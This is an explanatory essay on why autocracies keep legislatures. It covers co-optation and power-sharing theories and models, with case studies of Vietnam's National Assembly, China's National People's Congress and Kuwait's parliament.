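# Legislatures in Autocracies: Co-optation, Power-Sharing and Their Possible Fate Under an AI Controller

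## What legislatures in autocracies look like

An autocracy is a country whose citizens cannot replace the people in charge through free and fair elections. Nearly all autocracies have a legislature, an assembly whose members debate bills and vote on them. Political scientists find this puzzling because a ruler who commands the army and the courts could govern by decree, without paying several hundred legislators or risking their objections. *Legislatures and Legislative Politics without Democracy* (Gandhi, Noble and Svolik 2020) divides the puzzle into three questions: what these assemblies and their members do, whether outcomes would differ without them, and why dictatorships have them at all.

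Legislatures have become more common in autocracies over time. Meng, Paine and Powell (2022), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, found that an average of 78 per cent of the world's autocracies had at least one legislative chamber from 1945 to 1989, and 92 per cent from 1990 on. The share with elections open to more than one legal party rose much faster, from 22 to 69 per cent. So most Cold War chambers sat without any contest between parties, and rulers evidently saw some use in them anyway.

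That count includes any chamber, however idle. Tavana and York (2025), in *Legislative Cooptation in Authoritarian Regimes*, applied a stricter test with data from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which scores political institutions country by country. Of 87 autocracies in 2020, 55 always needed the legislature's approval to pass a law, 23 usually needed it and 5 did not. (These total 83, so four countries are missing. The article gives the first group's share as 63 per cent in one place, which is out of 87, and 66 per cent in another, which is out of 83.) Even where the legislature's approval is required, the result of the vote may be certain in advance.

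### Terms

The *ruler*, or autocrat, is the person or small group at the top, such as the Emir in Kuwait or the Communist Party's leadership in Vietnam. *Elites* are people, such as generals or provincial party secretaries, who control enough troops, offices, money or followers to help or harm a ruler. A ruler needs the support of only some elites, and these make up the *elite coalition*. For a military ruler, the coalition might be the officers whose units surround the capital. *Outsiders* are groups outside the coalition that might oppose the ruler, such as the Muslim Brotherhood in Jordan.

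*Co-optation* means winning the cooperation of possible opponents by giving them benefits or a place in the regime. Jordan is a standard example, which Meng and colleagues take from earlier work by Jennifer Gandhi. King Hussein gave the Muslim Brotherhood a say in schooling and religious affairs, and the group moved its complaints from the streets into parliament. The Brotherhood received a *policy concession*, a change in policy made to win someone's cooperation. The other kind of benefit is *rents*, private material gains from political position, such as a minister's chance to steer government contracts to relatives.

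*Power-sharing* is a stricter term, which Meng and colleagues reserve for deals that divide the spoils and also give the other side the means to punish the ruler for breaking them. Letting rebels keep their weapons after a civil war qualifies. Saudi Arabia's bargain, in which citizens get well-paid public jobs and stay out of political organising, does not, because the citizens have no means of defending those jobs. The extra condition addresses the *commitment problem*, which is that nobody believes a promise that no one can enforce and that the promiser will later gain by breaking. For example, a government that offers redistribution during mass protests has a strong incentive to break its promise once the protesters go home.

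A *rubber-stamp legislature* approves nearly everything put before it, as China's full congress does. A *semi-active legislature* questions ministers or changes bills but cannot remove the ruler. Vietnam's is the usual example.

### Vietnam's National Assembly

Vietnam is a *single-party regime*, an autocracy that bans all opposition parties. On 15 March 2026, voters elected the 500 deputies of its National Assembly to five-year terms in 182 multi-seat districts. Most of the selection happens before the vote, in a sequence of steps that Lê (2026) describes in *Việt Nam's 2026 general election*.

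The Standing Committee of Vietnam's outgoing National Assembly first decides how many seats each institution should have in the next one. According to VietNamNet's *12 to 14 Politburo and Secretariat members to serve*, the plan for 2026 reserved 13 seats for the Ministry of National Defence, 3 for the Ministry of Public Security, 15 for the government and its agencies, 145 for full-time deputies at central institutions and 25 for the Fatherland Front, the umbrella organisation for the Party's mass associations. The Front then holds conferences to agree on candidates. After the second conference, in February, 1,041 candidates remained, only 23 of them self-nominated, according to VietNamNet's *1,041 candidates shortlisted for 16th National Assembly*. Voters then gave their views on the candidates at meetings held where the candidates live. The final list had 864 names, including four self-nominated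 candidates, none of whom won.

Provincial authorities also decide who runs against whom, as Malesky, Todd and Tran (2022) describe for the 2016 election in *Can Elections Motivate Responsiveness in a Single-Party Regime?* They place central nominees, often high officials from Hanoi who may never have visited the province, in districts with fewer rivals per seat. Even with this help, 15 of 193 central nominees lost in 2016. In 2026 only two of 216 lost, the best result for central nominees in sixteen terms, according to Viet Nam News' *Voter turnout in general election hits record high* (2026). The other candidates that year had roughly a 44 per cent chance of winning. Voters therefore have a choice, but mostly among local nominees whom the Front and the provinces have already approved.

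Vietnam's 16th National Assembly has 214 central and 286 local nominees, and 18 of its members are from outside the Communist Party, according to the official tally in People's Army Newspaper's *16th N.A. election affirms strong political awareness, civic responsibility, social consensus*. Women were 45 per cent of the candidates and 30 per cent of the winners. Some foreign coverage, such as a Reuters report in ThePrint, described the candidates without Party membership as independents. AVPI's *Vietnam's 16th National Assembly Election* (2026) rightly warns against this reading, because nearly all of these candidates went through the same nominating bodies as the Party members.

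Two-fifths of deputies serve full time, the legal minimum and the highest share yet, compared with about a third in the 2016–2021 assembly. Full-time deputies run the committees or keep provincial offices, where they receive petitions. They also see bills early, and in September 2026 they went over 17 drafts before the autumn session, according to Viet Nam News' *Full-time deputies press for quality* (2026). Part-time deputies keep their ordinary jobs and come to Hanoi for the plenary sessions.

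There are two regular sessions a year. Malesky and colleagues give the order of business:

1. Delegates receive the final list of bills.
2. They meet in caucuses, each made up of several provincial delegations. The doors are closed and nobody limits how long a delegate may speak.
3. They question ministers in *query sessions*, usually on live television.
4. They debate the bills on the floor under time limits, with preference for speakers who know the subject.

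A single delegate may not introduce a bill, but may propose amendments and vote on them.

Vietnam's National Assembly ended a 27-day session on 21 November 2026. Deputies passed 38 laws, held the term's first query session (on finance, and on science and technology) and postponed a revised postal law to the next sitting, according to VietNamNet's *16th National Assembly adopts 38 laws, 18 resolutions, completes major workload* (2026). That brought the year's total to 62 laws over three sessions, including an extraordinary one in August. Deputies voiced more than 2,000 opinions at the August session, according to Viet Nam News' *Lawmakers clear full agenda at first extraordinary session* (2026). Despite this volume of discussion, voting was nearly unanimous in November, when 491 of the 494 deputies present backed the closing resolution, according to VietNamNet's *16th National Assembly concludes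 second session* (2026). These outlets are state media, so their head counts are fairly reliable, but they are a poor guide to how frank the debate was.

### China's National People's Congress

The National People's Congress (NPC) is about six times the size of the Vietnamese assembly and sits far less often, meeting once a year for around ten days in March. According to China Daily's *National People's Congress*, its deputies are elected by 35 electoral units rather than by ordinary voters: the people's congresses of the provinces, a congress of army servicemen, and separate bodies for Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

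These units sent 2,977 deputies to the current congress when it opened in 2023. By 6 November 2026 the number was down to 2,839, according to Xinhua's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会公告 〔十四届〕第二十号* (2026). A seat gives little protection to someone who has fallen out of favour. Nine deputies had lost theirs just before that date, four of them from the military and the armed police. Another 19, including nine military officers, were removed in February, according to Associated Press' *19 deputies of China's legislature, including 9 military officers, removed* (2026).

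More than a third of the deputies to China's National People's Congress are Party or government officials. *The National People's Congress* (2024) argues that for most members the seat is a mark of recognition from the national leadership, and that only Standing Committee members come close to being real legislators.

That committee had 175 members at the start of the term. According to NPC Observer's *FAQs* (2025), a guide from a website that tracks the congress, it meets for a few days near the end of every second month and passes the great majority of China's laws. A typical bill starts in a five-year legislative plan, which the committee's unelected staff draw up. A ministry, a specialised committee of the NPC or the staff themselves write the text. Committee members then discuss it in small groups at three separate sessions. Between sessions, the staff and a law committee collect comments,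 usually including some from the public, and redraft the bill, taking account of the Party leadership's views. To pass, a bill needs the votes of a majority of all members. The process took about ten months on average in the previous term. A Council of Chairpersons, made up of 16 current or former senior officials of the Communist Party and the small parties allied with it, controls the agenda throughout.

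Over a few days at its November 2026 session, the committee passed decisions on 15 laws, including one on Antarctic activities and a revised water law, and dismissed the industry minister, according to CRI's *14वीं एनपीसी स्थायी समिति का 25वां सत्र संपन्न* (2026). It also moved 12 former provincial party chiefs and governors into leading posts in the legislature, which AsiaOne's *China shifts former provincial leaders to legislature in 'soft retirement'* (2026) treated as a way to ease them into retirement.

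The full congress votes last, on a few bills that have already been through the committee. Delegates discuss the bills within their delegations before the closing vote. Thirty delegates together may submit a bill, but the presidium that runs the session almost always sends it to a committee instead of putting it on the agenda. A single delegate may send a "suggestion" to a government agency, which must reply. This power is modest, but it is probably more useful than submitting a bill for a delegate with a complaint about a ministry.

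### From rubber stamp to semi-active

The full NPC is at the weak end of the range. It has never voted down a bill, budget, nomination or any other item. In March 2026 it approved the government's work report by 2,759 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions (Changhao 2026, *NPC 2026*). The Supreme Court's report met the most opposition, with 44 votes against and 15 abstentions, together about 2 per cent of those voting.

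The Standing Committee is harder to classify. Only one bill in its history, an amendment to the Highway Law, has failed to win a majority, but the committee has shelved four others, most recently in 2017. NPC Observer also reports that arguments behind the scenes softened a 2016 law on foreign non-governmental organisations. It doubts that the committee still pushes back under Xi Jinping, since the Party now insists that the committee seek instructions on major issues.

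Vietnam's assembly has somewhat more influence, because delegates question ministers in public and sometimes change bills. But according to the Reuters report in ThePrint, it has virtually no power to challenge the Party's key decisions, including those on who holds office. Its chairman, Trần Thanh Mẫn, closed the November session by listing the Party's "comprehensive leadership" among the lessons for improving the assembly's work.

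Kuwait's National Assembly, until the Emir suspended it in 2024, was much stronger than either. It had 50 elected members, and up to 16 ministers appointed by the Emir could also vote. No law could pass without the assembly's approval. Its members could investigate the executive, and a new Emir needed majority approval there for his choice of Crown Prince. Tavana and York found that members voted against the cabinet about one time in ten. Yet they had no part in choosing ministers, and the Emir could dissolve the assembly whenever he liked, as long as new elections followed within 60 days. Only two assemblies after 1992 lasted their full four years. Kuwait's was still a semi-active legislature by the definition above, so that category includes legislatures with very different levels of power.

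Scholars disagree about why autocrats keep legislatures. Some think a legislature buys off potential opponents, who stop fighting the regime from outside in exchange for rents and policy concessions inside it. Others think it binds rulers to their allies, because rulers who have given allies a formal say can't take it back without consequences. A third group thinks rulers use delegates and election returns to learn what citizens want and which officials they dislike. Still others see the legislature mainly as a display of strength, in which landslide elections and lopsided votes persuade potential opponents that resistance is hopeless.

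## The view that a legislature buys off potential opponents

The political scientists Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski gave this view its best-known form. They begin with two problems a ruler faces. Outsiders may rebel, and even peaceful ones may not work, save or invest much in a country run for someone else's benefit. In *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (2007), they point out that most rulers need bankers to lend, peasants to grow food and scientists to do research. Force can solve some of this, but it works better against guerrillas than against universities, and it is costly.

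Rulers differ in how much they need citizens' cooperation and how strong an opposition they face. A ruler who can export oil or copper depends less on citizens' effort, and an opposition with an unpopular ideology or no organisation poses little threat. Gandhi (2008) argues in *Political Institutions under Dictatorship* that a ruler with a weak opposition and little need for cooperation has no reason to make concessions, and so doesn't need a legislature, whereas other rulers have to offer something.

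### The model

Gandhi and Przeworski (2006), in *Cooperation, Cooptation, and Rebellion under Dictatorship*, formalize the argument. In their model, a ruler faces an opposition that wants different policies. The ruler can offer it policy concessions, a share of the rents, or both, and the opposition either cooperates or rebels.

The opposition's choice depends on its chance of overthrowing the ruler and on what it would suffer if it failed. A stripped-down version of the calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this sets the price of peace. Let *q* be the chance that a rebellion succeeds, *W* the value of taking power and *L* the loss from a failed attempt. Then

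value of rebelling = *qW* − (1 − *q*)*L*

If *W* = 100 and *L* = 50, rebelling is worth −5 when *q* is 0.3, so the opposition stays quiet even if it gets nothing. Rebelling is worth 10 when *q* is 0.4 and 40 when *q* is 0.6. The ruler has to offer at least that much to prevent a revolt, so a stronger opposition gets more. Repression reduces what the ruler has to offer. If *L* doubles to 100, an opposition with a 0.6 chance of winning will accept 20 instead of 40.

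Gandhi's book describes three possible outcomes. In *cooperation*, the threat of revolt is too small to matter, and the ruler makes concessions only to get people to work with the regime. In *co-optation*, the threat is serious, and the ruler concedes enough to prevent a revolt. In *turmoil*, the ruler concedes too little, and the opposition rebels.

In the model, rulers who need more cooperation concede more on policy and share fewer rents, while rulers who face a greater threat of rebellion give more of both. A plausible explanation for the first result, which looks odd, is that people who like a regime's policies may put more effort into the economy. The ruler then recovers some of what the policy concession gave up, and needs less money to keep those people content.

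None of this explains why a ruler would need a legislature. The 2006 article assumes that policy concessions require legislatures and parties, and uses a model to show when rulers make such concessions. Anyone who thinks a ruler could make the same concessions in private can accept the mathematics and still reject the conclusion. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption, which Gandhi and Przeworski defend in words in their 2007 article.

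### Why a chamber might work better than private payments

A ruler can easily pay rents to particular people in private, "directly out of the autocrat's pocket", as the 2007 article has it. A policy concession usually has to become a law or regulation that applies to everyone, and somebody has to negotiate the wording. Gandhi and Przeworski think a legislature suits this work because the ruler decides which groups may enter, those groups can state demands without appearing to resist the regime, and the two sides can bargain without much public scrutiny before publishing the agreement as law. This gives the opposition a real chance to gain something while the ruler keeps control of the bargaining.

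The 2007 article's main illustration is King Hussein's deal with the Muslim Brotherhood over schooling and social policy. A private payment to the Brotherhood's leaders would have changed nothing in the schools, and ordinary members might well have seen it as a bribe. With seats in parliament, the leaders could press for what their followers wanted, and the king could grant some of it without seeming to give in to a crowd. The article covers the case in one sentence, drawing on research by Jillian Schwedler, so the example does little to test the theory.

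Edward Gierek, a former leader of Poland's Communist Party, described a similar calculation. He said in a 1990 interview that he had intended to fill a quarter of the Polish parliament with Catholic deputies to broaden the regime's political base. This is a ruler's own account of co-optation as a motive, though he gave it in hindsight and was describing only a plan.

Gandhi and Przeworski expect rulers to concede no more than they must. A single party may be enough when the opposition is weak, since it offers careers to people willing to collaborate and lets some groups make demands from inside. The workers' movement in communist Poland, for example, could mobilise at first because it had standing within the Party. An opposition with a real chance of overthrowing the ruler can insist on legislative seats for its own parties.

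Independent parties are a risk to autocrats. Brazil's military rulers set up a pro-government party and an official opposition party, but in 1967–1968 the two parties rejected a tax bill and a trade bill, and refused to lift the immunity of a member whom the military wanted to prosecute for insulting the armed forces. Such defeats are unusual. Gandhi and Przeworski cite earlier research in which autocrats got more than 96 per cent of their bills through the legislature. They add that this figure does not count any changes that members win before the final vote, which is when, under the theory, most concessions should happen.

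The weak point of this theory is the comparison with other forms of bargaining. A ruler could instead pick negotiating partners, meet them privately and issue a decree. Malesky and Schuler (2010), in *Nodding or Needling*, a study of Vietnam's assembly, note that the theory needs legislatures to work better than direct talks with outside groups. Elections may give legislatures one advantage, because they help a ruler find out which local figures people follow. A legislature also stays in place after the first deal, so a group with a new complaint already has somewhere to take it.

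### Seats as a source of rents

A second version of the view leaves out policy bargaining and treats a seat mainly as access to rents, as in Ellen Lust-Okar's work on Jordan and Lisa Blaydes's on Egypt. Gandhi and Lust-Okar (2009) use the term "competitive clientelism" for such elections in their review of the field, *Elections Under Authoritarianism*. Candidates compete to become the go-between who brings jobs, permits and other favours from the state to a district. Voters know that the parliament has little power over policy, and they choose someone with good connections.

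In this version, a ruler who could simply hand out rents may hold an election instead to avoid having to choose the winners. If a king appointed every member of parliament, each ambitious family he passed over would have a reason to resent him. In an election, candidates spend their own effort and money to win over voters, and the losers may accept the result as fair, or at least blame themselves. An election also brings popular local figures onto the regime's side, and the risk of losing the next one keeps them from becoming lazy. Gandhi and Lust-Okar suggest that rulers may even benefit from high turnover, since it lets people without a seat hope for one.

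Elections can also divide the opposition. When a ruler lets some parties compete and bans others, the legal parties have something to lose. They may then quarrel over whether to take part, form alliances or accept the result. This can happen even if the parliament does nothing important, as long as a seat in it is worth having.

Malesky and Schuler point out that this explanation applies only where members receive substantial payments or have some power over budgets and appointments. Vietnamese delegates have neither, because their pay is low and the Ministry of Finance decides how to divide the budget under the supervision of senior Party members. So the rent version may be right about Jordan and Egypt but explain little about Vietnam.

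### Why would a ruler enrich a possible enemy?

Beatriz Magaloni, a political scientist at Stanford, raised this objection in a 2006 book. A violent opposition could spend its new wealth on fighting the ruler. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, used a simple game to show why payments might fail. It has three steps:

1. A rival decides whether to build a subversive organisation, for example by arming followers or making contacts in the army.
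2. The ruler decides whether to pay the rival an amount *t*.
3. The rival decides whether to rebel.

Let *O* be the value of holding office. A rival with an organisation already enjoys a fraction *f* of that value, perhaps by controlling a region and taxing it. Rebelling costs *r* and succeeds with probability *v*. Leaving aside the cost of the organisation, which the rival has already paid, the choice at step 3 is between

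- staying quiet: *fO* + *t*
- rebelling: *vO* − *r* + *t*

The payment is in both lines, so it doesn't affect the decision. The ruler can foresee this and pays nothing. A rival who never built an organisation cannot overthrow the ruler, so the ruler has no reason to pay that person either. Loyal people therefore get nothing, which gives them a motive to become dangerous.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the ruler hands over the whole payment before the rival decides whether to revolt, and that the rival keeps it either way. A seat in parliament provides its benefits over several years, and a member who joins a revolt will presumably lose the rest. If rebels forfeit the payment, *t* disappears from the second line, and a large enough payment prevents a revolt. The objection is therefore much stronger against cash paid upfront than against a seat. Magaloni's own solution also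 relies on future rewards, namely careers in a ruling party, but she focuses mainly on bargains between rulers and insiders.

Policy concessions avoid part of the problem, because the Muslim Brotherhood couldn't use a new school curriculum to buy weapons, though it might have gained followers through it. But Magaloni's other objection applies to policy concessions too. Once an opposition group has given up its plans to rebel and taken its seats, the ruler can ignore its demands or remove it. Opposition parties in autocracies seldom have enough votes to block a law. If the ruler listens to them because they could start a riot, their influence comes from that threat, not from their seats. According to Gandhi, King Hussein closed and reopened Jordan's parliament four times, so no group's place there was secure.

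Gandhi and Przeworski could reply that a strong opposition is usually still strong a year later, so a ruler who needed its cooperation when making the deal will still need it. That seems right, and would explain why some of these bargains last. But it also means that the legislature doesn't solve the commitment problem. It is a convenient place to make a deal, and the deal lasts as long as the opposition could cause trouble without it.

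### Does co-optation tame an opposition?

Sofia Fenner, a political scientist at Colorado College, observes that almost all scholars agree co-optation helps autocratic rule last. In *Shouting in a Cage* (2023), her book on North Africa, she accepts that co-optation weakens oppositions but disputes the usual explanation, that parties sell out in exchange for benefits. She studied two co-opted parties, the Wafd in Egypt and the Istiqlal in Morocco, and concluded that co-optation is less reliable than this explanation implies, because opponents who seem tame can later turn on the ruler.

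Fenner describes co-optation more as a contest between interpretations than as a corrupt bargain. For example, a party might present its seats as a foothold for reform, while its critics call them proof that it has sold out. If enough people believe the critics, the party loses support, even if its leaders took no money and never changed their minds. But it may survive the damage and confront the regime years later. In a review also titled *Shouting in a cage*, Dendere (2024) goes further than the book and stresses that co-opted parties can still pursue reform from within government.

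How much this counts against the model depends on why parties turn against the regime. If a party breaks with the regime because the ruler has become weaker, then *q* has gone up, the old offer is no longer enough, and the model would predict the break. A party that turns because a younger generation sees its past differently is much harder to fit into the model, since neither side's strength need have changed. Two parties in two countries are too few to show how common each kind of turn is, but they make it unsafe to assume that the regime has neutralised a party just because it holds seats.

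### What the view predicts

The theory's first prediction is about where legislatures should appear, and the 2007 article tests it on 139 countries between 1946 and 1996. Gandhi and Przeworski gave each ruler a score for each year: 0 for no parties (or several parties but no legislature), 1 for a single party, and 2 for more than one party in the legislature. They expected lower scores in countries that depend on mineral exports, and higher scores for rulers with stronger oppositions and for civilian rulers, who have no royal court or army of their own to help them govern. All three predictions held. Civilian rulers had a legislature 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for monarchs and for military rulers.

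The statistical model put 63 per cent of the country-years in the right category, compared with 37 per cent for guessing the most common category every time. However, one of its measures of opposition strength is just the score under the previous ruler. Gandhi and Przeworski argue that existing parties are hard to ban, so a ruler who inherits them faces a better organised opposition, but inertia would produce the same pattern. Gandhi and Lust-Okar note that many autocracies took over parliaments that colonial powers had created, and warn against inferring why an institution began from what it does now.

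Several other predictions follow from the view:

- **Membership.** Seats should go to people with followers outside the elite coalition. In a one-party assembly it is hard even to say who these people would be. Malesky and Schuler suggest provincial notables, religious or ethnic leaders, and prominent business people as candidates.
- **Behaviour.** Such members should speak for their followers, within limits. The regime needs someone whom the followers trust but who won't wreck the negotiations, so its rules for nominating candidates should affect who speaks up and about what.
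- **Cooperation.** Members who receive rents or policy concessions should support the regime more often in return, which Tavana and York were able to check against voting records in Kuwait.
- **Policy.** Laws should move towards what the co-opted group wants. If the group loses its power to cause trouble, the concessions should shrink, even if it keeps its seats.
- **Survival.** Rulers who concede too little for the threat they face should fall sooner. But a ruler with a weak opposition and no legislature should last about as long as one with a strong opposition and a suitable legislature. A plain comparison of autocracies with and without legislatures might therefore find no difference even if the theory were correct.

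If the rent version is right, members would instead spend their time getting jobs and contracts for themselves and their districts, seats would change hands often, and hardly anyone would care what was in the bills.

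## The view that a legislature binds the ruler to allies

Some of the people best placed to overthrow a ruler already work for the regime. A general with troops near the capital can be more dangerous than a protest movement. The view that legislatures bind rulers concerns this elite coalition, whose members the formal models call the ruler's *allies*. The commitment problem is severe for them because they are due their reward after they have done their part, when the ruler may need them less.

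The price of the allies' loyalty works like the price of peace with outsiders, so a simpler version of the same sum will do. As an illustration with invented numbers, let control of the state be worth 1. A revolt succeeds with probability *p* and costs the allies *c*, win or lose. Then

value of revolting = *p* − *c*

and the ruler has to offer the allies at least that much. With *p* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.1, the floor is 0.3. With *p* = 0.05 the result is negative, so the floor is gone and the allies will stay quiet for nothing.

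But *p* can change. Suppose some officers have just crushed an uprising, *p* is 0.4, and the ruler promises them 0.3 every year from then on. Within a year the ruler has sent the best commanders to distant posts, *p* has fallen to 0.05, and the ruler no longer has any reason to pay. The officers can foresee this while they are still strong, so they may prefer to revolt at once. AI might also lower *p* if it did the work of soldiers and officials.

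### Meetings that expose cheating

The political scientists Carles Boix and Milan Svolik (2013) argue in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* that regular meetings make such bargains last longer. They start from the secrecy of autocratic politics. Allies often don't know how much money the regime has taken in, so they can't tell whether they are getting their share. They also can't take the ruler to court, because an authority strong enough to enforce the deal would limit the powers that the ruler and the allies want to keep for themselves.

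In the working-paper version, Boix and Svolik model each period of joint rule, which could be a year, as follows:

1. The year turns out good or bad. A good year yields 1 and a bad year yields nothing.
2. Only the ruler sees which it was. The ruler announces the result, truthfully or not, and pays the allies their agreed share or says there is nothing to pay.
3. The allies see only what they receive. An ally who gets nothing can't tell a bad year from theft.
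4. The allies stay loyal or consider backing a challenger.

The allies can punish the ruler only by revolting. To deter theft, they must be ready to revolt whenever they go unpaid, even in bad years when the ruler was honest, so some rulers will fall without having cheated anybody.

In the model, regular meetings fully reveal the year's proceeds to the allies. These meetings could be a periodic review of revenue and spending, or a council that the ruler must consult on major policies. The allies no longer revolt when proceeds are low, because they know the ruler isn't hiding any. They revolt if the ruler keeps their share or stops holding the meetings, both of which they can see.

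The ruler also gains from this and becomes more likely to keep the deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that seven years in ten are good, the allies' share is half, a revolt succeeds half the time, and the ruler values next year's income at 0.8 of this year's. Cheating in a good year gains the ruler 0.5.

Without meetings, an honest ruler faces a revolt in three years out of ten and so has a 15 per cent chance of losing power each year. That makes future years in office worth about 1.09 in total. The expected loss from provoking a revolt is half of that, discounted by a year, or 0.44. This is less than the gain from cheating, so the ruler cheats. With meetings, an honest ruler is safe in bad years, and future years in office are worth 1.75. The expected loss from provoking a revolt rises to 0.70, which is more than the gain from cheating, so the ruler pays the allies. Meetings change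 the ruler's choice by making office more valuable to keep, even though the allies have no more troops than before.

The deal holds without meetings only if a revolt would succeed at least 63 per cent of the time. Meetings lower that threshold to 36 per cent. Below 36 per cent, meetings still reveal a theft, but a revolt is too unlikely to succeed to deter the ruler. If a revolt has a 5 per cent chance of success, for example, the ruler gains 0.5 by cheating and faces an expected loss of 0.07.

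A rival coalition's chance of success depends partly on how much power the ruler holds personally. Suppose a government needs 60 per cent of the power in the country to survive. A ruler with 20 per cent needs allies who hold another 40. A rival coalition that united everyone else would have 40 per cent, and would need another 20 from the ruler's allies, or half of their power. If the ruler's own share rises to 35 per cent, the ruler needs allies with only 25, and a rival would have to win over four-fifths of that. If the ruler holds more than 40 per cent, no coalition without the ruler can reach 60.

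Each ally also has to guess what the challenger would pay and how the other allies see the offer. In the model, an ally joins a revolt only if the offer looks good enough, and it has to look better when more allies must defect, when the ruler pays well, and when the punishment for a failed revolt is severe. A ruler can therefore make up for low pay with harsher punishment.

The working paper's main example of such a body is the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee. After 1953 its members again followed the formal rules on agenda and membership, which had existed only on paper while Stalin was too strong to unseat. In 1957 several members suspected that Nikita Khrushchev meant to get rid of them, and they tried to remove him first. They failed, but the episode fits the argument that regular meetings give allies an early warning.

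The Politburo was not a legislature, though, and the model does not require one. Boix and Svolik list parties and advisory councils alongside parliaments. If the generals and ministers already meet every week in a smaller group, a chamber of several hundred people adds little to what they know. So the model explains why elites meet regularly better than it explains why a ruler keeps a parliament.

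A parliament is more likely to bind the ruler if it controls something the ruler needs. After England's revolution of 1688, as Meng and colleagues describe, budgets lasted one year and did not roll over, and Parliament controlled the army's funding. The king had to ask Parliament for money regularly, which gave members a chance to see how he was spending it. Few autocratic legislatures have that much control over the budget. This may be one reason why *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) reports limited evidence that legislatures stabilise autocracies in this way.

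### A wrong to one ally becomes known to all

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), Roger Myerson, an economist at the University of Chicago, has allies meet to learn how the ruler has treated other allies, rather than to learn how much there is to share, as in Boix and Svolik's model.

His model has a leader who must beat a rival to take power and then beat further challengers who appear at random. Supporters, whom he calls captains, fight for the leader at some cost to themselves and expect an income afterwards. Between battles the leader can govern without them and is tempted to stop paying them. The captains' ability to share information with each other restrains the leader.

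Myerson works through an example in which ruling brings in 90 a year, a challenger appears every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. He compares three kinds of leader:

| Kind of leader | What happens after the leader cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which the leader can recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ruler, who deals with each captain separately | Only that captain stops fighting | 12 captains |
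| Ruler with a weak court | All the captains refuse to fight the next challenger | 16 captains |
| Ruler with a strong court | All the captains turn on the leader, who falls at once | 38 captains |

Competition between leaders with strong courts settles at 30 captains each. Against a force of that size, an absolute ruler or one with a weak court can't recruit anybody. A ruler with 30 captains must pay each of them 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, which takes 75 of the 90 available each year. The remaining 15 a year is worth 100 to the ruler after allowing for the risk of defeat, while keeping all 90 a year until the next challenger arrives is worth 360. A weak court lets the ruler do this, so nobody believes the promise of 2.5, whereas under a strong court a ruler who broke the promise would get nothing.

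Even an honest leader's preferences change after victory. A leader who wants 30 captains before a battle would be better off paying only about 23 of them once safe. A strong court stops the leader from dropping the other seven, which is why they were willing to fight.

The captains don't need proof of every grievance. If one of them stops coming to court, the others can guess that something is wrong. A captain who is being paid also has little reason to complain falsely, since that income would end if the court turned on the leader.

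Myerson extends the argument to parliaments. He argues that a written constitution restrains a ruler when the ruler's supporters would react to a breach of it as they would if the ruler cheated one of them. But if the members of the court regard some group as alien, the ruler can rob that group without losing anyone else's trust. A legislature that works like Myerson's court might therefore protect the elite coalition and do nothing for the rest of the population.

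Rulers such as Stalin and Ivan the Terrible are hard for this theory to explain, because they killed or tormented their own courtiers and stayed in power. Myerson replies that they spread enough suspicion to keep people from acting together, and that their early supporters must have misjudged them. That is possible, but it weakens the theory, because a leader seeking power has good reason to seem trustworthy, and supporters may have no safe way to talk to each other by the time they discover their mistake.

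Boix and Svolik disagree with Myerson about what decides a revolt. They doubt that shared expectations matter most when people are risking their lives, and they put more weight on material facts such as how power is divided. On their view, a ruler who wants to escape the deal has to take away the allies' troops or money, while on Myerson's it may be enough to make the allies stop trusting one another. Both seem to be dangers for the allies, and the second is probably easier for the ruler.

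### When spoils amount to power-sharing

Under the strict definition of power-sharing, paying allies well counts only if they can also enforce the deal. Meng and colleagues give selectorate theory as an example that doesn't meet this condition.

In the selectorate theory of political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several co-authors, the *selectorate* is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it that a leader needs to stay in office. In each round, the ruler and a challenger bid for supporters with private rewards and public goods. If the ruler wins, the supporters receive what the ruler offered. Then a new challenger appears and the bidding starts again. Nothing supporters receive in one round stops the ruler from replacing them in the next, so Meng and colleagues class these payments as pure transfers of spoils.

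The supporters can threaten to defect to the challenger, but they could do that before they made any deal, and the deal didn't strengthen the threat. Selectorate theory can't explain why a ruler would accept a legislature with real powers, though it may still be right about how much rulers pay and to whom.

Meng and colleagues describe two ways of enforcing a deal. One is through institutions. A ruler might give allies a regular say over policy, so that they receive their share by default and the ruler has to make an effort to take it back. The other is through force, as when an ally becomes defence minister and has direct contact with troop commanders.

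Institutional enforcement faces a problem called the *Catch-22 of weak institutions*. A ruler creates a legislature to make promises believable, but a legislature that the ruler can easily close or fill with loyalists can't do this. It would already have to be strong to help. After the change of regime in 2019, Sudan's generals promised elections within 39 months. No institution could hold them to it, and the army was still in charge in 2022. Very strong institutions have the opposite drawback, because a small concession may grow until the ruler has given away far more than intended. A ruler who foresees this may refuse to make any concession.

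Force can make up for weak institutions. If the members of a legislature have troops or followers of their own, and the chamber lets them agree on when to use these, a ruler who breaks a promise risks retaliation. Meng and colleagues count this as enforcement by force, even though the visible institution is a parliament. So two chambers with identical rules can differ completely in how well they bind a ruler. Meng similarly argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain leaders only when they give other elites access to the state.

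For a ruler to share power at all, three conditions have to hold:

1. *Challenger credibility.* The challenger, who may be an ally or an outsider, can credibly threaten to punish a ruler who refuses to share.
2. *Challenger willingness.* Once the ruler has shared power, the challenger prefers to leave the ruler alone.
3. *Ruler willingness.* The ruler prefers the lost rents and new constraints to the punishment.

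Cameroon's first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, took office without broad support and could easily have lost power, so his rivals' threats were credible. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire had led a mass independence movement, and his rivals had little to threaten him with.

The punishment can be economic instead of a revolt, and it can come from people who would not be much use in a coup. Merchants in medieval Europe could hide their wealth from tax collectors, and many kings gave them seats in parliament in return for taxes on trade. Settlers in Britain's American colonies could decline to invest, or stay in Europe, unless they had some protection from the governor, and they got elected assemblies. These are two of the better cases for the binding view because they involve actual legislatures, which gave people something they couldn't get from a private understanding with the ruler.

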